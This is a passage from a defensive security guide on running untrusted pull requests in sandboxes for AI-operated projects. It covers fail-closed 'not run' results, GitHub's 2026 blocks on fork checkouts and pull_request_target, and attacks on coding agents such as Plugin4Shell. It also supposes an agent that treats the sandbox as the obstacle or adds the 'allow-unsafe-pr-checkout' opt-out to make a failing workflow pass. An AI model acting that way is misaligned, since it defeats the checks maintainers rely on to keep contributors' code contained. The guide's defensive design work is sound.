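*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix. After fetching the code, the agent checks which commit is in the folder and stops unless it matches the pinned commit. Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes by 21 September. Microsoft had not, and Google didn't plan to because it was retiring Gemini CLI.

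AIR argues that marketplaces can't solve this by themselves. It sells protection for agent add-ons, so it has an interest in saying so, but the argument is sound because the agent does the fetching. A marketplace could at most limit plugins to hosting sites that forbid such branch names, which in practice means GitHub, and even that wouldn't fix a variant of the flaw in Gemini CLI.

A launcher that fetches submissions by commit identifier could make the same mistake, and the project might then review one version of the code and test another. `copy_in` should therefore compute the identifier of the code that arrived and raise an error if it differs from the one the launcher requested. The sandbox tests similarly check that the sandbox's settings took effect. For example, the connection test checks that Docker removed the network when given the option `--network=none`.

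### Passed, failed and not run

| Result | When the launcher gives it | What the project may do |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | The limits held, the run ended in time, and every test on the main branch's list passed | Continue to review and a possible merge |
| Failed | The limits held and the run ended in time, but a listed test failed or is missing from the report | Return the change to the contributor |
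| Not run | Anything else | Read the code, queue it, retry or notify a person, but not merge |

"Not run" means that the project has no usable result for the tests as a whole. It includes runs that exceeded the 15-minute time limit, even though the contributor's code did execute, so the launcher should also record whether the submission entered the sandbox.

Many systems can record only a pass or a fail, so they record tests that didn't run as one or the other. GitHub Actions has long reported a job as successful when a workflow condition makes GitHub skip it, so tests that never started can satisfy a merge rule. To avoid this, the project can require a status for merging that only the launcher can post, and have the launcher post it only after the tests pass.

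A security check can also produce no warnings because it never ran. Anthropic's *security guidance* describes a Claude Code plugin that installs a software package the first time it runs. If the installation fails, the plugin does a simpler review of commits. For customers who use Claude through another company's cloud service, it doesn't run its model-based reviews at all. A project that treated the absence of warnings as approval would then accept unreviewed code.

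GitHub's *Block pull requests with exposed secrets from merging* (2026) describes a merge rule, introduced in September, that requires both a completed scan of the latest commit and no open alerts. Without the scan requirement, a scan that never ran would look the same as a clean one.

When a submission is marked "not run", a simple static analysis tool can check its code immediately. The results can help a maintainer decide which submissions are urgent, but a submission stays "not run" even if the tool finds no problems.

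The submission can also wait in a queue, which should hold only the commit identifier. If the contributor has sent a newer commit by the time the sandbox works again, the launcher should test that one. Limiting how many submissions each contributor can queue prevents one account from filling the queue.

The launcher can retry automatically, but only a few times. If one start in 100 fails for a temporary reason, and the failures are independent, three attempts in a row will all fail about once in a million. Three failures therefore probably have a lasting cause, such as a missing package or a wrong setting, which a fourth attempt would not fix.

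The system should not automatically retry a run that fails after the submission has entered the sandbox, because the contributor's code could have caused the failure. Two retries would give malicious code 45 minutes of computing time instead of 15, and two more chances to attack the sandbox.

Finally, someone has to repair the machine, so the launcher should send a maintainer one notice for each cause, with the number of submissions waiting. Maintainers would soon stop reading the notices if they got a separate one for every pull request. The notice should not include a button for running the code anyway.

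### Removing every other way to run the code

In Claude Code, one wrong setting can restore the fallback to running code without a sandbox. A launcher written only to run submissions in a sandbox has no such setting, because it contains no code for running them any other way. It accepts only a commit identifier. Maintainers who want to debug a test without the sandbox can do so with their own code on another machine.

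An agent should be able to call the launcher but not change it. Even without an attacker persuading it, an agent trying to make the tests pass could decide that the sandbox is the obstacle. The launcher's code and settings should be in a separate repository that no agent can write to. The agent may suggest a change, such as more memory, and a person can make it.

The submission must not be able to influence the sandbox either. Under the pull_request event, GitHub uses the workflow file from the pull request, so a contributor could delete the step that calls the launcher and run the tests directly. The code would have only a read-only token, but it would run on the project's runner with that machine's network access. The launcher should therefore start from outside the workflow, for example when GitHub notifies the project's own server of a new pull request.

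The project also has to find its older workflows. If one of them still runs `make test` on every pull request, contributors' code will keep running there regardless of the launcher's checks.

GitHub has begun to move such decisions out of the workflow file. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* explains that an attacker with access to a repository could previously run malicious code by editing a workflow file. Now administrators can list who may start workflows and which events may trigger them, and GitHub checks the list before each run. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI*, reports that the feature left preview on 17 September and that rules can apply to a single workflow file.

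These rules separate write access from permission to start a workflow, which used to come together, so an agent could push repairs to a branch without being able to start a workflow. They don't control what the code can reach once a workflow has started, so they complement a sandbox but can't replace it.

### A runner whose kernel forbids namespaces

Suppose a small project can't get microVMs from its hosting company and tests submissions in a bubblewrap sandbox. An administrator then upgrades the project's runners to Ubuntu 24.04, whose default policy stops bubblewrap from creating namespaces.

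1. At 9:00 a stranger opens a pull request. The launcher saves "not run" for its latest commit.
2. `build_sandbox` starts bubblewrap. The kernel refuses to create the namespaces, and bubblewrap exits with a permission error.
3. The error handler keeps the result at "not run", and the launcher deletes the empty working folder. No file from the pull request has reached the runner.
4. The launcher tries again on the same machine and then on the second runner, which has had the same upgrade. Both attempts fail, and it stops at 9:01.
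5. A message on the pull request tells the contributor that the tests haven't run because no sandbox is available, and that the change is in the queue. The merge rule requires "passed", so no agent can merge it.
6. A static reader examines the change and finds nothing suspicious. The maintainer can see this verdict, but the merge stays blocked.
7. The maintainer gets one notice with bubblewrap's error message. The message is safe to show to an agent as well, because it dates from before any contributor's file entered the sandbox.
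8. At 13:30, with 12 pull requests waiting, the administrator adds an exception for bubblewrap and leaves the policy in force for other programs.
9. The launcher builds a sandbox, all four tests and their controls give the right results, and the stranger's change passes at 13:45.

The failure cost the contributor less than five hours. With a fallback, the code would have run within seconds with the runner's own permissions.

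The sandbox tests also protect the project from a bad repair. If the administrator had got rid of an error by leaving out the bubblewrap option that isolates the network, bubblewrap would have started normally. But the probe would have connected to the project's server from inside the sandbox, so the launcher would have kept returning "not run".

### GitHub's new defaults

In 2026 GitHub began to refuse some dangerous arrangements by default. It had previously tended to leave permissive settings alone so that existing workflows would keep working. Houwing recalls in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (2026) that GitHub made the default token read-only in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories. A year earlier it had added a setting to stop workflows from approving pull requests, but still allowed approval by default.

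| Refusal | Starting date | What GitHub blocks | How a project can opt out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `actions/checkout`, version 7 | 18 June 2026 | Fetching a fork's code in some workflows that have credentials | Set `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` to true |
| Agentic Workflows | Part of the product's default settings | Running an agent on a pull request from a fork | List the forks to allow |
| Policy for public repositories | Due on 2 December 2026 | Any workflow that pull_request_target triggers | Allow the event in the project's own policy |

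The new checkout component refuses a fork's code under pull_request_target and in workflows that start after a pull request's own workflow has run. GitHub scheduled the same change for older supported versions on 16 July. Workflows that use a general version label, such as "v4", would receive it automatically, but those pinned to an exact commit would not.

That exception affects projects that followed GitHub's security advice. GitHub (2025) recommends pinning so that an attacker who takes over a component can't change the code a workflow uses. It also lets administrators make unpinned workflows fail. *GitHub Actions is a trap* (2026) gives a simplified version of the workflow that exposed Trivy. The workflow's checkout step requests the pull request's code in one of the forms that version 7 refuses, but it also pins the component to an exact commit. A workflow like that would have stayed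 vulnerable after July until someone upgraded the pinned component.

Agentic Workflows, which GitHub released for general use in October, skips pull requests from forks unless the maintainer lists the forks to accept. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, the system compares the repositories' ID numbers, so renaming a repository doesn't affect the check. By default, Agentic Workflows also runs only for people with write access to the project.

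Agentic Workflows also restricts what the agent can read when a check is inconclusive. If a maintainer supplies a special token for reading GitHub, the system checks whether the repository is public. If it is public, or if the system can't tell, it shows the agent only material from people who can push code there. But this protection is off by default if the workflow uses only GitHub's standard token.

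GitHub's policy on pull_request_target is the broadest refusal because it stops the workflow from starting. GitHub postponed enforcement from 2 November to 2 December, according to its *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026). The policy doesn't apply to private repositories or to projects that already have their own rules for events.

Before enforcement, the policy ran in what GitHub calls evaluate mode. Workflows continued as usual while GitHub recorded which ones the policy would have blocked. GitHub also enforced the policy for two hours on 9 November and again on 16 November so that maintainers could find affected workflows.

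Evaluate mode is a sensible way to introduce a rule that may break thousands of workflows, but it fails open, because a malicious pull request still runs and is only recorded in a report. GitHub set an end date, which helps. A project can introduce its own launcher the same way with less risk by running the sandbox tests on its maintainers' commits for a few weeks before accepting code from strangers.

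During the two trial periods, blocked workflows appeared as failed runs with an error message, even though nothing in them had run. This is safe, because a failure can't lead to a merge, but misleading. An agent that sees only "failed" might start repairing a contribution that nobody has tested.

### What GitHub's blocks miss

The checkout component can refuse only the downloads it carries out itself. GitHub says that version 7 doesn't cover code from an unrelated repository or a fork's code that a workflow fetches with an ordinary Git command. It also doesn't cover workflows that start when someone comments on an issue or pull request, like the one hackerbot-claw attacked at Akri. *github actions is the weakest link* (2026) illustrates the danger of comments with a malicious Python package that came out ten minutes after a stranger left one on GitHub.

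The checkout component also can't stop a workflow from pasting a branch name into a command. *github actions security in python packages* (2026) counts 21,166 repositories of Python packages whose workflows may insert outside text into commands this way, and 7,025 with triggers that a security scanner considers dangerous. These are upper limits, because the scanner checks only the workflow files, not settings that might prevent an attack. But they suggest that refusing some checkouts leaves a common flaw in place. Blocking pull_request_target removes both dangers only for that event.

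The protections in Agentic Workflows depend on how a maintainer sets up each workflow. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that they don't cover extra jobs that a maintainer adds or write permissions given directly to a workflow.

All three refusals have an opt-out, which some projects need. For example, a workflow may have to fetch a fork's files with credentials present to compare them as text. GitHub named its opt-out `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` so that reviewers and scanning tools would notice it easily. The name warns people well, but an agent asked to fix a failing workflow may see only a setting that makes the error go away. An AI-operated project should therefore have an ordinary program reject any agent's patch that adds this setting or allows `pull_request_target`, and leave both decisions to a maintainer.
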